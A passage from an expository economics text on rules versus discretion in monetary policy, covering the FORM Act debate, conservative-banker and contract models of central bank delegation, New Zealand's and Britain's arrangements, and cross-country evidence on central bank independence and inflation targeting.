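Supporters and opponents disagreed about how tightly the bill would bind the Federal Reserve. In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization Act of 2015* (2015), Jeb Hensarling of Texas said that the Federal Reserve could choose any rule it liked, even "a rousing game of rock-paper-scissors", and depart from it whenever it thought circumstances required. Maxine Waters of California replied that the bill would put monetary policy on autopilot. Yellen objected above all to the enforcement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would have decided whether the Federal Reserve was complying with its rule. After every finding of non-compliance and every change of rule, it would also have had to conduct a full review of monetary policy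 and report to Congress. Yellen thought this would expose interest-rate decisions to short-term political pressure.

Yellen also cited a study by Federal Reserve economists of what would have happened if the Fed had followed the reference rule after the financial crisis and made clear that it would keep following it. They estimated that unemployment would still have been above 6 per cent in late 2015, and inflation slightly below zero. This is a strong argument against following the rule through a slump, but a weaker one against a bill that allowed departures from it.

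Both sides' arguments depended on how much the reviews would constrain the Federal Reserve. If it kept "unfettered discretion", as Hensarling said, the bill could have done little about time inconsistency, because people would have known that the bank could still abandon its plan. If the reviews were unpleasant enough to change the bank's behaviour, they would have worked as a commitment, and the quality of the rule would have mattered a great deal. The Senate never passed the bill.

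### Kocherlakota's case for discretion

Narayana Kocherlakota, who ran the Minneapolis Federal Reserve Bank and sat on the Federal Open Market Committee from 2009 to 2015, thought the bill was a mistake because the committee already paid too much attention to the Taylor rule. In November 2009 unemployment was 10 per cent and inflation was 1.1 per cent. Kocherlakota found that the typical member expected that, even under the best policy, unemployment would still be 7 per cent and inflation 1.5 per cent three years later. So the committee was aiming for a slow recovery on both, even though faster progress on one would have helped the other. Its aims were close to the forecasts of its staff, who had assumed that it would raise interest rates again as the Taylor rule prescribed.

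The staff had also simulated a better policy, in which the rate stayed near zero until unemployment fell to about 5 per cent. In the simulations, announcing this policy in 2010 would have returned unemployment to its pre-crisis level about a year sooner. The committee did wait until unemployment reached 5 per cent, but people had not known that it would. In late 2009, professional forecasters expected the first rate increase with unemployment still near 10 per cent. The Federal Reserve therefore carried out roughly the right policy but lost much of the benefit because people had not expected it. This counts against the Taylor rule, but it also supports commitment.

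Taylor called Kocherlakota's paper "amazingly contrarian". According to Brookings' *On the merits of monetary policy rules*, he replied that more than half of the committee's members, on average, had said their interest-rate forecasts differed materially from the staff's. A Cato Institute critique included the joke that the FORM Act would then only require the committee to do what Kocherlakota said it had been doing all along. Alan Blinder liked the paper better but thought its link to the Taylor rule was tenuous, because the interest rate was already near zero and the staff did not expect it to rise for years. Svensson (2016), in *Comment on Kocherlakota*, accepted that a more expansionary policy had been feasible.

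Kocherlakota's theoretical argument does not depend on this history. Suppose a central bank can see pressures on inflation that nobody could write into a rule, and that these vary with a standard deviation of s points. Under the best possible rule the bank can't offset them, so the average squared gap between inflation and the level that is best for society is s². With discretion the bank offsets them but aims b points away from that level, so the squared gap is b². (Shocks that nobody can foresee add the same amount to both.) Discretion is better if s is larger than b. With s = 0.5 and b = 0.25, the loss is 0.25 under the rule and about 0.06 under discretion. If b is 2, as in the worked example of the inflation bias, the loss under discretion is 4 and the rule is far better. This comparison uses the best possible rule, and a badly chosen one can do worse than discretion even when the bias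 is large.

The choice between a rule and discretion then depends on the size of the inflation bias. Kocherlakota estimated it at no more than 0.25 percentage points for the Federal Reserve, since core inflation averaged over five years had not exceeded 2.25 per cent in two decades. The estimate was fair in 2016. It is less reassuring with core inflation at 3.3 per cent ten years later, although tariffs and an energy shock explain some of the rise and would have raised inflation under an unbiased bank too. Kocherlakota also admits he has no advice on how to keep the bias small. The comparison also omits options between a rule and full discretion, such as the cap on inflation that Athey and colleagues recommended.

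### A benchmark that binds nobody

No law obliges the Federal Reserve to follow the Taylor rule, so the rule cannot solve the problem that Kydland and Prescott described. It can still help reputation constrain the bank, because people can compare the bank's decisions with it. Plosser distrusted legislation because it would draw Congress into technical decisions. He suggested that the Federal Reserve publish the results of several rules each quarter and discuss its own choice in relation to them. It would then more or less have to explain any large difference. Since 2017 its reports to Congress have usually included such a comparison. Mishkin (2017), in *Making Discretion in Monetary Policy More Rule-Like*, also argues that a central bank need not choose between a rule and discretion. Taylor (2017), in *Rules Versus Discretion*, acknowledges that the line between them is hard to draw in practice.

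Kocherlakota proposes that Congress instead require the Federal Reserve to publish a joint forecast for jobs and prices, and to explain why it is not doing more to close any gap between the forecast and its goals. A committee that has to explain departures from a formula has a reason to stay close to it, even when the formula is wrong. In 1930 many Federal Reserve officials judged policy by a benchmark of their own, which treated low interest rates and low bank borrowing as signs of easy money. Both were low, so in September they seriously considered tightening while prices were collapsing.

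Large departures from the Taylor rule are more informative than small ones. Data revisions can move the formula's rate by more than half a percentage point within a year, and a different choice of r* can move it by more than a point. A central bank that sets its rate half a point away from the rule may therefore have done nothing unusual. One that sets it 2 points below every reasonable version of the rule has either seen something the formula leaves out or given in to the temptation to inflate, and the public can fairly ask which.

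## Delegation to an independent central bank

A government that cannot bind itself to a formula can still choose who sets interest rates. Delegation means giving a decision to someone whose aims, incentives or tenure differ from one's own. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) showed that a society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the society does. The banker has full discretion, so nobody has to specify in advance what to do in every circumstance. People expect low inflation because they know the banker will still want it after they have set wages and prices.

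### A tougher banker

In the worked example of the inflation bias, nothing disturbed the economy, and a banker who cared only about inflation would have been ideal. Shocks make such a banker costly. Adding one to the equation for output gives

y = π − πe + ε

Here ε is a supply shock, such as a failed harvest or a cheaper source of energy, that lowers or raises output at any given level of surprise inflation. It averages zero and has a variance of 9, so a typical shock moves output by about 3 per cent. People set wages and prices before they know the shock, but the bank chooses inflation after seeing it, so it can soften a bad shock with some surprise inflation.

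Society's loss is still ½π² + ½λ(y − k)², with λ = 0.5 and k = 4. The banker minimises the same expression with a weight of w in place of λ, which leads to

π = wk − wε/(1 + w)

y = ε/(1 + w)

Average inflation is wk. A banker with a lower w produces less inflation on average but lets more of each shock fall on output. If σ² is the variance of the shock, society's expected loss is

½[w²k² + w²σ²/(1 + w)²] + ½λ[k² + σ²/(1 + w)²]

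| Banker's weight on output | Average inflation | Inflation after a shock of −3 | Output gap after a shock of −3 | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as society) | 2 | 3 | −2 | 7.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.6 | −2.4 | 6.12 |
| 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.93 | −2.63 | 5.96 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6.25 |
| Full commitment | 0 | 1 | −2 | 5.5 |

The last row shows a bank that could bind itself in advance to the rule π = −ε/3. Its inflation averages zero and it responds to shocks as society would like, a combination that no choice of w achieves.

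The best weight in this example is about 0.14. A banker slightly tougher on inflation than society lowers average inflation noticeably and still responds to shocks almost as well as society wants. If a banker who cares only about inflation begins to care a little about output, the rise in average inflation does little harm, and every recession becomes milder. Rogoff's ideal banker therefore puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation. If the variance of the shocks were above 24, a banker who ignored output would do more harm than one who shared society's aims.

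Rogoff, in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, gives the example of a country that needs to prepare for a war and would benefit from inflating away part of its debt. A bank that cared only about inflation would refuse. Robert Hall, in a comment printed with Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, compares the problem to sentencing. A judge with discretion over each sentence will be too lenient, because the sentence cannot deter a crime that has already happened. Appointing tough judges would help, but they might also convict the innocent.

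In Rogoff's account, once wages are set, Congress may sincerely complain that the tough banker keeps interest rates too high. It reappoints the banker anyway, because next year's wages depend on who will be in charge. Matthew Canzoneri objected that the public can never be sure what a banker wants. Rogoff replied that people can learn something from a candidate's career, friends and past statements, as they do with politicians. A long term of office can also help, because it gives an official more to lose from a damaged reputation. A government can therefore make the bank more patient without finding anyone who hates inflation.

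### A penalty or a lower target

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, found a way to remove the inflation bias without weakening the response to shocks. The government appoints a banker who shares society's aims and charges a penalty of f for each point of inflation. The banker's best choice then satisfies

π + λ(π − πe + ε − k) + f = 0

If f = λk = 2, the penalty exactly cancels the attraction of extra output. People expect zero inflation, the banker chooses π = −ε/3, and society's expected loss is 5.5, the same as under full commitment. The same penalty works for every shock because, in this model, the temptation does not depend on the shock.

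The banker still cares about output. After a shock of −3, the banker raises inflation to 1 per cent and accepts a penalty of 2. After a shock of +3, inflation is −1 per cent and the banker receives a bonus of 2. The payments average zero, but the salary must still be high enough for someone to take the job.

The contract has to suit the banker's preferences, however. A banker who cares only about inflation and faces the same penalty would choose inflation of −2 per cent every year to collect the bonus. Society's expected loss would be 8.25, worse than with no contract. Walsh (1995) accepts in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* that a contract based on inflation alone works only if the banker weighs inflation against unemployment as society does.

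Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, in a paper that reached a journal in 1997, showed that the government can get the same result without paying anyone. It gives the banker an inflation target below the rate that is best for society, by exactly the amount of the bias. In the example the target is −2, so the banker's cost of inflation is

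½(π + 2)² = ½π² + 2π + 2

The middle term is Walsh's penalty, and the last is a constant that does not affect any decision. If society's ideal inflation rate were 2 per cent instead of zero, the official target would be zero and inflation would average 2 per cent, so the bank would miss its target by 2 points in a typical year. Svensson conceded that people might not fully believe such a target, but thought it would be much easier to introduce than a contract.

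An inflation target is riskier than a contract if the government is unsure of the banker's preferences. If the banker minds missing the target twice as much as society does, the effective penalty is 4 instead of 2, whereas a contract fixes the penalty itself. *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty* finds that the contract does better when the banker's preferences are uncertain, because inflation varies less.

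Both devices also work less well if high unemployment lasts for years after a recession, because the temptation to inflate then changes with the state of the economy and a constant penalty or target removes only its average. Svensson proposes a target that moves with the economy and a banker who is somewhat tougher on inflation than society is. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, also find that a tough banker is useful when the temptation varies. In their model, wage setters learn something about the coming shock before they sign their contracts.

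### An escape for large shocks

A central banker who is tough on inflation does the most harm during a very large shock. Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, proposed that the government keep the power to dismiss or overrule the banker, but face a penalty for using it.

Suppose that the banker cares only about inflation, that people expect zero inflation, and that overruling the bank adds 12 to the government's loss. After a shock of ε, the government would like inflation of (4 − ε)/3 per cent. Its gain from overruling the bank, before subtracting the 12, is 0.75 times the squared difference between this rate and the bank's. With no shock the gain is only 1.33, so the government leaves the bank alone, and the bank can keep inflation at zero through any shock down to −8. With a shock of −11, the government would like inflation of 5 per cent and would gain 18.75 by overruling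 a bank that kept inflation at zero. To prevent that, the bank raises inflation to 1 per cent, which reduces the gain to exactly 12. With a shock of −14, the bank raises inflation to 2 per cent.

The government never overrules the bank in this model, because the threat is enough. If shocks follow a bell curve, one worse than −8 happens about four times in a thousand, so the escape clause hardly affects what people expect. But if the cost of overruling the bank were below 1.33, the government would do it in an ordinary year.

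An escape clause can also name the circumstances in which it applies, but such a clause is hard to draft. Rogoff notes that a clause suspending a rule in wartime must define war, and that a vague clause is open to abuse. Omitting the clause is also risky. Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, argues that central banks' failure to use an escape clause quickly in 2008 made the recession deeper and longer.

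### Who chooses the goal?

Debelle and Fischer distinguish two kinds of central bank independence. A central bank has goal independence if it can choose the final aims of policy, for example by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has instrument independence if it can choose how to pursue its aims, which in practice means setting interest rates without the government's approval. A bank ordered to make the money stock grow by 4 per cent a year would have neither. When they wrote in 1994, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, while the Federal Reserve had both, because its legal mandate was vague enough to let it largely choose its own goals.

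The theories of delegation support instrument independence but not goal independence. Walsh argued that even a tough banker has some inflation bias and would gain by handing over to someone tougher. In the worked example, a banker with a weight of 0.14 on output would choose a successor with a weight of about 0.05, who would choose one with 0.02, and so on towards zero. A bank that sets its own goals therefore ends up ignoring unemployment, however much society cares about it. Walsh suggested that this might help explain why central bankers were calling for mandates that mentioned only inflation.

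### New Zealand's contract with one person

New Zealand passed a law resembling Walsh's contract several years before Walsh published the theory. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989* made price stability the "primary function" of monetary policy. Before appointing a Governor, the finance minister had to agree written policy targets with that person and publish them.

The early agreements defined price stability as consumer price inflation of 0 to 2 per cent. They also listed events that could excuse missing this target, including a jump in import prices, a change in sales taxes, a natural disaster, and a disease that killed much of the country's livestock. All of these are supply shocks, so a Governor could not use a boom in spending as an excuse.

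*Time for Parliament to reform the governance of the Reserve Bank* (2015), a post on the New Zealand economic policy blog Croaking Cassandra, points out that the Act gave all the bank's powers to the Governor personally. The Governor was therefore responsible for the result, and the government could dismiss the Governor if the bank missed its targets. Walsh had shown that a rule of firing the central banker when inflation passes a critical level can work as well as the best contract. The threat is believable even if the government secretly welcomes the extra output, because it can hire a replacement and still wants low inflation in future. In practice, dismissal was a matter of judgment, and the Governor, Donald Brash, kept his job when inflation went above 2 per cent in the mid-1990s.

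The Act also constrained the government. Walsh (2015), in *Goals and Rules in Central Bank Design*, stresses that ministers could change the target only in public and could not interfere with how the bank pursued it. Roger Douglas, the finance minister who began the reform, wanted to make monetary policy harder to manipulate for short-term political ends. Ministers did keep an override like Lohmann's, which let them direct the bank to pursue a different objective for up to a year, but only by a published order.

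### Britain's remit and open letters

In its first week in office, in May 1997, Britain's new Labour government gave the Bank of England the power to set interest rates. The Bank of England Act 1998 put the change into law. *The fallacies of central bank independence* (Forder 2022), a sceptical review, treats the Act as the practical end of a very rapid worldwide revolution in economic policymaking. Inflation fell in many of the countries that made their central banks independent, though economists disagree about how much of the fall independence caused.

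Under the Act the Treasury defines price stability at least once a year, in a document called the remit. Since the end of 2003 the target has been 2 per cent consumer price inflation. A committee of nine, including four members from outside the Bank, votes on the interest rate. If inflation is more than 1 percentage point above or below the target, the Governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor, the British finance minister, explaining why inflation missed the target, what the committee is doing about it, and how long the committee expects the miss to last. A Governor first had to write one in April 2007.

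The Treasury can instruct the Bank in "extreme economic circumstances". It must present its order to Parliament, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. Even with approval, the order can last three months at most.

An open letter is a much milder penalty than dismissal. The target also differs from Svensson's, because the government sets it at the inflation rate it wants, and the Governor must explain inflation that is too low as well as too high. If the committee wanted extra output, as the banker in the model does, the remit would not cancel the temptation, and inflation would average more than 2 per cent. The British design therefore depends on choosing members who do not want extra output, or who care enough about their reputation to resist the temptation. The Act helps by making the Bank's duty to support growth and employment subject to price stability.

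### Constrained discretion

Ben Bernanke and Frederic Mishkin called this kind of arrangement "constrained discretion". In a 1997 article quoted by Money and Banking, they described some useful strategies as "rule-like" because such strategies make central banks look ahead, which keeps the banks from repeatedly choosing policies with bad long-run effects. The constraint is the inflation target, which sets where inflation should be in a couple of years, once temporary shocks have passed. The bank has discretion over how to get there, so it can let inflation rise for a while after an oil shock instead of causing a deep recession. In the model, the target fixes the average of π, and the bank chooses how to respond to ε.

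Such a constraint does little about the stabilisation bias, which comes from the bank's response to shocks.

A legislature could instead constrain the bank with an interest-rate rule, as the bills in the US Congress proposed. Walsh compared the two approaches in a 2015 paper, using a model estimated from data, and found that society should judge the bank by its inflation target and give no weight to departures from a rule like the one in the 2014 House bill. He found that a rule based on the gap between actual output and its efficient level deserved some weight, but that gap is even harder to measure than the ordinary output gap.

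### Moving the problem elsewhere

All of these arrangements assume that the government will leave them in place. Bennett McCallum argued that it has no reason to. A government that wants surprise inflation once people have set their wages would also want to waive the banker's penalty, raise the target or appoint someone more obliging. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, he concludes that contracts between governments and central banks do not remove the motive for inconsistency but "merely relocate it". Obstfeld, in *Issues in Monetary Policy*, makes a similar point about Walsh's contract. Politicians have to commit to paying exactly what it promises, so the assumption of commitment "slips in through the back door".

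Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, turned this objection into a model, which Rotondi (2000), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation: Do We Really Need Prohibitive Reappointment Costs?*, sets out in detail. The government announces a penalty for inflation, and people set wages. The government can then change the penalty before the bank acts, but a change of size d costs it ½cd². With λ = 0.5 and k = 4, the model gives these results:

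| Cost of changing the penalty (c) | Penalty announced | Penalty applied | Inflation | Discount factor needed to sustain zero inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2.31 | 1.38 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.95 |

If the government loses nothing by changing the penalty, it will cancel it. People foresee this, so inflation is 2 per cent, the same as without delegation. The more the government would lose by changing the penalty, the lower inflation is, but inflation reaches zero only if that loss is infinite.

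More surprisingly, the last column shows that delegation raises the required discount factor above the 0.67 found earlier for a government that sets policy itself. With c = 1, the government gains 0.53 by secretly softening the penalty, compared with 1.33 from breaking its own promise of zero inflation. But a year without people's trust now makes it worse off by only 0.62 instead of 2, because the penalty still holds inflation down. Delegation therefore reduces the loss from distrust by a larger proportion than the gain from cheating.

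### How a law can bind its makers

The objection is older than McCallum's paper. Rogoff recalls that referees of his 1985 article called an independent central bank a superficial veil that the government could strip away whenever it liked. Rogoff replied that revoking independence takes time. In the United States, changing the central bank's charter requires committee hearings, debates and votes. Lenders lose from surprise inflation, so their representatives have a reason to delay the change whenever they can.

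Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini pointed out that the law has to be hard to change only for as long as existing wage and price contracts run. If most wages are fixed for a year and a repeal takes eighteen months, people can renegotiate before the inflation arrives. Even a quicker change is worth much less to the government if it happens in public, because people about to sign contracts will allow for it.

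Jensen's result also depends on the assumption that small changes to the penalty cause the government almost no loss. Suppose instead that any change causes the same fixed loss, as in Lohmann's model. If people expect zero inflation and the banker has Walsh's contract, the government can gain at most 1.33 by changing the penalty, whatever the shock. A fixed loss above 1.33 would therefore protect the contract completely.

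Giordani and Spagnolo argue in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence* that such costs should be expected, because political institutions can slow the renegotiation of a contract, reduce what the government gains from it, or prevent it. Rotondi adds that a banker may have their own reputation to protect. If this leads the banker to keep inflation low even after the government loosens the penalty, loosening it achieves less. In Rotondi's version of Jensen's model, high but finite costs can then be enough.

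New Zealand's legal commitment has made changes to monetary policy goals public, but it has not stopped governments from making them quickly. After a change of government in 1999, the new Treasurer and the Governor replaced the existing targets in the middle of the Governor's term by signing a new public agreement, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Policy Targets Agreement*. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Monetary Policy) Amendment Act 2018* added employment to the purpose of monetary policy, alongside prices. Both changes were made openly and were not attempts to surprise people who had already signed contracts. But in December 2023 another new government removed the employment goal, and Parliament passed the change under urgency, without the usual public hearings. A parliament with a single chamber can evidently change such a law faster than most wage contracts expire.

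Informal pressure is harder to prevent than repeal, because the public may not see it. Obstfeld wonders whether politicians could pressure or bribe a tough central banker, and recalls Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, sitting beside Hillary Clinton at the State of the Union address. A government can also fill vacancies, one at a time, with more compliant people. Such steps are small and easy to take, as Jensen assumed. How well a law protects a central banker depends partly on who may dismiss officials and on what grounds, a question before the American courts in 2026.

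The reply to McCallum is therefore convincing only where the political system already makes some promises hard to break. Rogoff conceded that a central bank's usefulness depends on a country's political system and the commitments its legislature can make. If a legislature can already bind itself for a short time, delegation can extend that ability to interest rate policy, where a short commitment may be enough.

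### Unelected officials

Independence from politicians also lets central bankers ignore voters. According to White, some of the harshest critics of independence are economists who want rules. They argue that officials who can resist demands for inflation can also resist blame for incompetence or for choosing the wrong goals, and they suspect that central bankers like independence because they are comfortable answering to nobody.

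Surprise inflation shifts wealth from lenders to borrowers, and bringing inflation down quickly puts people out of work. Debelle and Fischer thought a central bank isolated from political pressure should not make decisions with such consequences alone. They singled out Germany's Bundesbank, which had a good record on inflation but did not have to account to the legislature for its behaviour.

Instrument independence answers part of this objection. Elected politicians choose the goal, and the bank has to explain in public how it is pursuing that goal. Voters who want a different inflation rate can elect a government that will change the target. The government gives up only the power to change course quietly after people have signed their contracts. McCallum objected that a government can reverse the delegation, but a delegation that no government could ever reverse would be hard to defend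 in a democracy. Walsh also argued that a bank that "focuses always and exclusively on price stability is likely to lose its independence".

The answer is incomplete because an inflation target does not tell the bank how quickly to bring inflation back to it. In the worked example, bankers who put weights of 0.25 and 0.5 on output respond to the same shock by accepting different amounts of inflation and unemployment. Neither New Zealand's 1989 Act nor the British remit gives a number for that weight. Debelle and Fischer saw no obvious reason why a government could not also announce a target for unemployment, such as 5.5 per cent. Without such guidance, the officials decide how much unemployment to accept for a faster return to the inflation target.

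## The evidence on independence and inflation targets

Economists have mostly tested the case for delegation by comparing countries. In rich countries, inflation has been lower where politicians have less control over the central bank. It is much harder to show that independence caused the low inflation, because governments choose their institutions, often when voters are already tired of rising prices.

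### Laws and governors

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compares sixteen OECD countries and rates each central bank's independence on a four-point scale. A chart in Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence* plots these ratings against average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 per cent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 per cent in Spain and New Zealand, where governments controlled the central bank. Inflation also varied more where governments were in control.

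Alesina and Summers found little sign that central bank independence affected the average level or variability of growth or unemployment. This fits poorly with Rogoff's theory, in which a central banker who is tough on inflation lets more of each shock fall on output. Perhaps the independent banks were not especially tough, or perhaps they avoided enough policy mistakes to offset the effect.

The sample is small, at sixteen countries, and conditions changed during the period. Until the early 1970s most of these countries fixed their exchange rates to the dollar, so their central banks had little control over inflation, however independent they were by law. The Congressional Research Service, in *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, objects to combining those years with the later ones. It also suspects that such studies find only the immediate cause of low inflation and miss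 the deeper one.

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, covered 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. They coded sixteen features of each central bank's law, such as the governor's term and the limits on lending to the government, and combined them into an index from 0 to 1. Because a law may not describe what happens, they also counted how often the governor changed. To stop a few hyperinflations from dominating the results, they measured inflation by the share of money's value that it destroys in a year:

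D = π / (1 + π)

Here π is a fraction, so inflation of 100 per cent gives a D of 0.5.

In the industrial countries, a rise of 0.1 in the legal index was associated with a fall of about 0.006 in D. A country with inflation of 7.5 per cent and an index of 0.2 could therefore expect inflation of about 4.8 per cent with an index of 0.6. Nearly all of this association came from the limits on lending to the government. The rules on appointing governors and on the bank's objectives added nothing significant.

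In the developing countries, legal independence made no detectable difference to inflation. Argentina, Peru and Nicaragua had above-average legal independence and some of the highest inflation in the world. Inflation was much higher, however, where governors changed more often. Where a governor lasted two years instead of five, D was higher by about 0.08, which is the difference between inflation of 10 per cent and 21 per cent. But governors can also lose their jobs because of high inflation, and Cukierman and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may partly reflect this.

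### What the low-inflation countries had in common

Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that the financial sector's opposition to inflation leads to both central bank independence and low inflation. Inflation hurts some people more than others, and banks and other financial firms have a strong reason to oppose it and good access to the officials who set policy. In Posen's account, where these firms are united and influential, they secure an independent central bank and protect it when it causes a recession. He argued that without this protection, a law granting independence does little to lower inflation.

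Posen could not measure the strength of this opposition directly, so he built an index from four features of a country. The index is higher if banks may also deal in securities or insurance, if someone other than the central bank supervises them, if the country is a federation, and if its legislature has few parties. In 17 OECD countries between 1950 and 1989, inflation was 1.3 percentage points lower where the index was higher by a typical amount. Once Posen included the index, legal independence had no significant effect on inflation.

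The result is a serious reason for caution about the earlier correlations, but it does not establish the role of the financial sector. A federal constitution might restrain inflation in many other ways, such as by making any law harder to change. Belgium has the highest score in Posen's sample, so its central bank should have been very independent, but Cukierman and colleagues put it in the bottom quarter for legal independence, and its inflation was still low.

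Posen also questioned the theory of credibility. If independence makes people expect low inflation, an independent bank should be able to bring inflation down with less unemployment. Three studies, including one of his own, found that disinflation did no less economic damage in countries with independent banks, and apparently did more. One possible reply is that people sign longer contracts where inflation is low, so wages there take longer to adjust to changes in policy.

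Comparing countries at one time cannot remove lasting differences between them, so it is better to look at what happens within each country after it changes its law. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) did this in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* for 52 countries from 1972 to 2005, 40 of which reformed their central banks. They expected reform to matter most where politicians face moderate constraints, because inflation is usually low already where constraints are strong, as it was in Britain before 1997, and the government can ignore the new law where they are weak. Zimbabwe, for example, gave its central bank more independence in 1995 and later had hyperinflation.

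The results broadly fit the theory. Across all 52 countries, reform had a small and statistically insignificant effect. Among the countries that reformed, D fell by about 0.1 where constraints were moderate and did not fall where they were strong. The evidence on weakly constrained countries is less clear, and in several tests their results did not differ reliably from those of moderately constrained countries.

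The estimate describes countries that started with very high inflation, and is little guide to what reform does for an ordinary one. Acemoglu and colleagues translate the fall in D into a 24-percentage-point fall in inflation at the sample's average rate of 58 per cent, but hyperinflations pull that average up. At the median rate of only 8 per cent, they get a fall of 11 points, which would mean falling prices.

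Acemoglu and colleagues describe their results as correlations. Governments often reformed the central bank as part of a larger programme against inflation. Argentina, for example, had tied its currency to the dollar shortly before its reform, and in Bolivia and Chile inflation was already falling. Government spending also tended to rise after reform in the middle group, perhaps because politicians who could no longer print money found other ways to reward supporters. In Colombia, President Ernesto Samper faced impeachment over drug money in his campaign and gave public employees large pay rises while the newly independent bank kept monetary policy tight.

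They also doubt that time inconsistency explains much of the high inflation in poorer countries. They think governments there print money because taxes and borrowing cannot cover their spending. If so, an independent central bank helps by refusing to lend to the government, which would also explain why limits on such lending mattered most in the industrial countries.

Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty*, examined how much inflation varies rather than its average. The study covered 89 reforms that made central banks more independent and found that inflation was about a quarter less variable five to nine years later. One would expect such a delay if people judge a central bank by its behaviour rather than its statute. The delay also leaves time for other causes to affect inflation, since many countries reformed in the 1990s and the years that followed were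 calm almost everywhere.

### Inflation targets and regression to the mean

New Zealand began to target inflation in 1990, and Canada, Britain, Sweden and others soon followed. Inflation fell in all of them. In *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?*, Ball and Sheridan (2004) tested whether it fell more than it would have without targets by comparing seven OECD countries that adopted them in the 1990s with thirteen that did not. The table gives average inflation in per cent, and the earlier period starts in 1985.

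| Period | Seven targeters | Thirteen others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before targeting | 5.84 | 3.72 | 2.12 |
| After targeting began | 1.88 | 1.95 | −0.07 |
| Fall | 3.96 | 1.77 | 2.19 |

Some or all of the extra fall of 2.19 points may have happened without targets, because the targeters started with higher inflation. Unusually high inflation tends to come down whatever a country does, since part of it is bad luck that does not last. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Ball and Sheridan compare it to a baseball consultant who advises batters to sleep beside their bats. Only players in a slump are desperate enough to try it, and when most of them improve, the consultant takes credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

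To allow for this, Ball and Sheridan compared countries with the same starting inflation. Each extra point of starting inflation went with an extra fall of 0.78 points, whether or not the country had a target. The targeters' higher starting point therefore accounts for 0.78 × 2.12 = 1.65 of the 2.19 points. That leaves about 0.55, and if targets had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 14 per cent of the time. Targets had no clear benefit for the stability of inflation, growth or long-term interest rates either.

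Portugal and New Zealand both had inflation above 10 per cent in the late 1980s. It fell to 1.9 per cent in New Zealand, which adopted an inflation target, and to 3.5 per cent in Portugal, which did not. But Portugal was preparing to join the euro, which required low inflation and a stable exchange rate. Eight of the thirteen countries without inflation targets, including Portugal, were preparing to join, and Germany and Switzerland had targets for the money supply. So the study mostly compares inflation targets with other forms of commitment. Ball and Sheridan got similar results when they left out all the euro countries, but that reduced the sample to five countries with inflation targets and five without.

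A sample of twenty countries can easily miss a real effect. At the usual confidence level, the estimate is compatible with anything from a 1.3-point reduction in inflation to a 0.2-point increase. Geraats used simulations to show how weak the tests are, and concluded that they "lack power to distinguish an oasis from a mirage". This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the study as proof that targets do nothing, but it isn't evidence that targets work. The more recent *An assessment of the performance of inflation targeting* still concludes that targets have been given more credit than the evidence supports.

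### When politicians press for lower rates

Other research examines what happens when an independent central bank gives in to political pressure. In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) searched American presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6.

Most such contacts are probably innocent, since a president may want advice in a recession. Drechsel therefore relied on an episode with a well-documented motive. In late 1971 Nixon wanted looser monetary policy before the next year's election, and he met Arthur Burns, the Federal Reserve's chairman, 34 times in six months. At Burns's swearing-in, Nixon had joked that he hoped Burns would independently conclude that "my views are the ones that should be followed". Nixon's secret recordings and Burns's diary both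 record the pressure. Between Burns's appointment and the election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes on the interest-rate committee favored tighter policy than the committee adopted.

Drechsel then used a statistical model of the American economy to look for similar shocks throughout the period. A shock counted as political pressure if it raised the number of contacts, lowered interest rates, raised prices and accounted for most of the jump in contacts in late 1971. Ten extra contacts in a quarter lowered the interest rate by about 1 percentage point and left prices about 4 per cent higher after several years. At that rate, pressure half as strong as Nixon's, sustained for six months, would amount to 17 contacts and raise prices by about 7 per cent.

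Drechsel assumed that prices rise in the first two quarters but placed no such restriction on later quarters, and the estimated rise did not reverse. The estimate is still imprecise and depends heavily on the Nixon episode. Without that episode, the effect on prices is close to zero after three quarters. Adding a second episode, Lyndon Johnson's pressure in the 1960s, gave results similar to those from the Nixon episode alone.

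The pressure did not raise output, although an ordinary cut in interest rates does. Drechsel thinks this is because the public could see the pressure. Newspapers reported on presidents leaning on the Federal Reserve, and expected inflation rose more than after other rate cuts. This matches the Barro–Gordon model, in which inflation that people foresee does not raise output. But Nixon wanted to win an election, which is a different aim from the public's, so the episode is stronger evidence for keeping politicians away from interest rates than for time inconsistency in a well-meaning central bank.

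Evidence from other countries supports the same conclusion. A study by Carola Binder, which *Jawboning the Fed* (2026) summarises, used news reports to track political pressure on 118 central banks. Inflation tended to be higher after politicians pressed for easier policy. But politicians may complain most about interest rates when inflation is already rising and the bank is about to raise them, so part of the association could come from inflation causing political pressure.

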